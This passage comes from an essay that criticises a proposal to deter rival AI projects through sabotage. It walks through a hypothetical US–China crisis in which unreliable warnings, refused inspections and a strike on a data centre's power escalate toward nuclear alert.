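About four out of five warnings would be false. If the analysts waited for a second, independent warning of the same quality, the chance that a flagged project was dangerous would rise to about 52 per cent, but they would miss 19 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 10 per cent. Officials who think that one missed project could mean permanent defeat may not want to wait.

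The American government asks to inspect the data centres. Chinese officials refuse, because inspectors could steal commercial secrets or help choose targets for an attack. They would have the same reasons to refuse even if the project were harmless, but the refusal makes the warning more convincing in Washington.

If a US president approved covert sabotage of Chinese data centres, Chinese engineers might blame the equipment failures on an ordinary fault and learn nothing about what the Americans want. If they suspected sabotage, officials might move the chips to better-protected sites and cut off outside access, which is a natural way to protect a cloud service. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate despite earlier warnings would provide "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". A country without such intentions could therefore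 seem to confirm them just by defending itself.

The Americans now disable the power supply to one of the sites. Chinese commanders see a blackout and a foreign intrusion but do not know whether the attack will stop there or spread to the systems that control their nuclear weapons. They put some of those weapons on alert, and American forces respond in kind. An error by a pilot, radar operator or submarine crew could now matter as much as it did in 1962.

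Either government could stop at any of these steps. China might allow a limited inspection, or a message through the new channel for AI incidents might persuade it that the Americans did not intend a wider attack. A president might also choose to look weak rather than retaliate, as Kennedy did after a Soviet battery shot down a U-2. But Kennedy knew which battery had fired, whereas the president in this example would have to hold back despite a 19 per cent chance that the warning was right.
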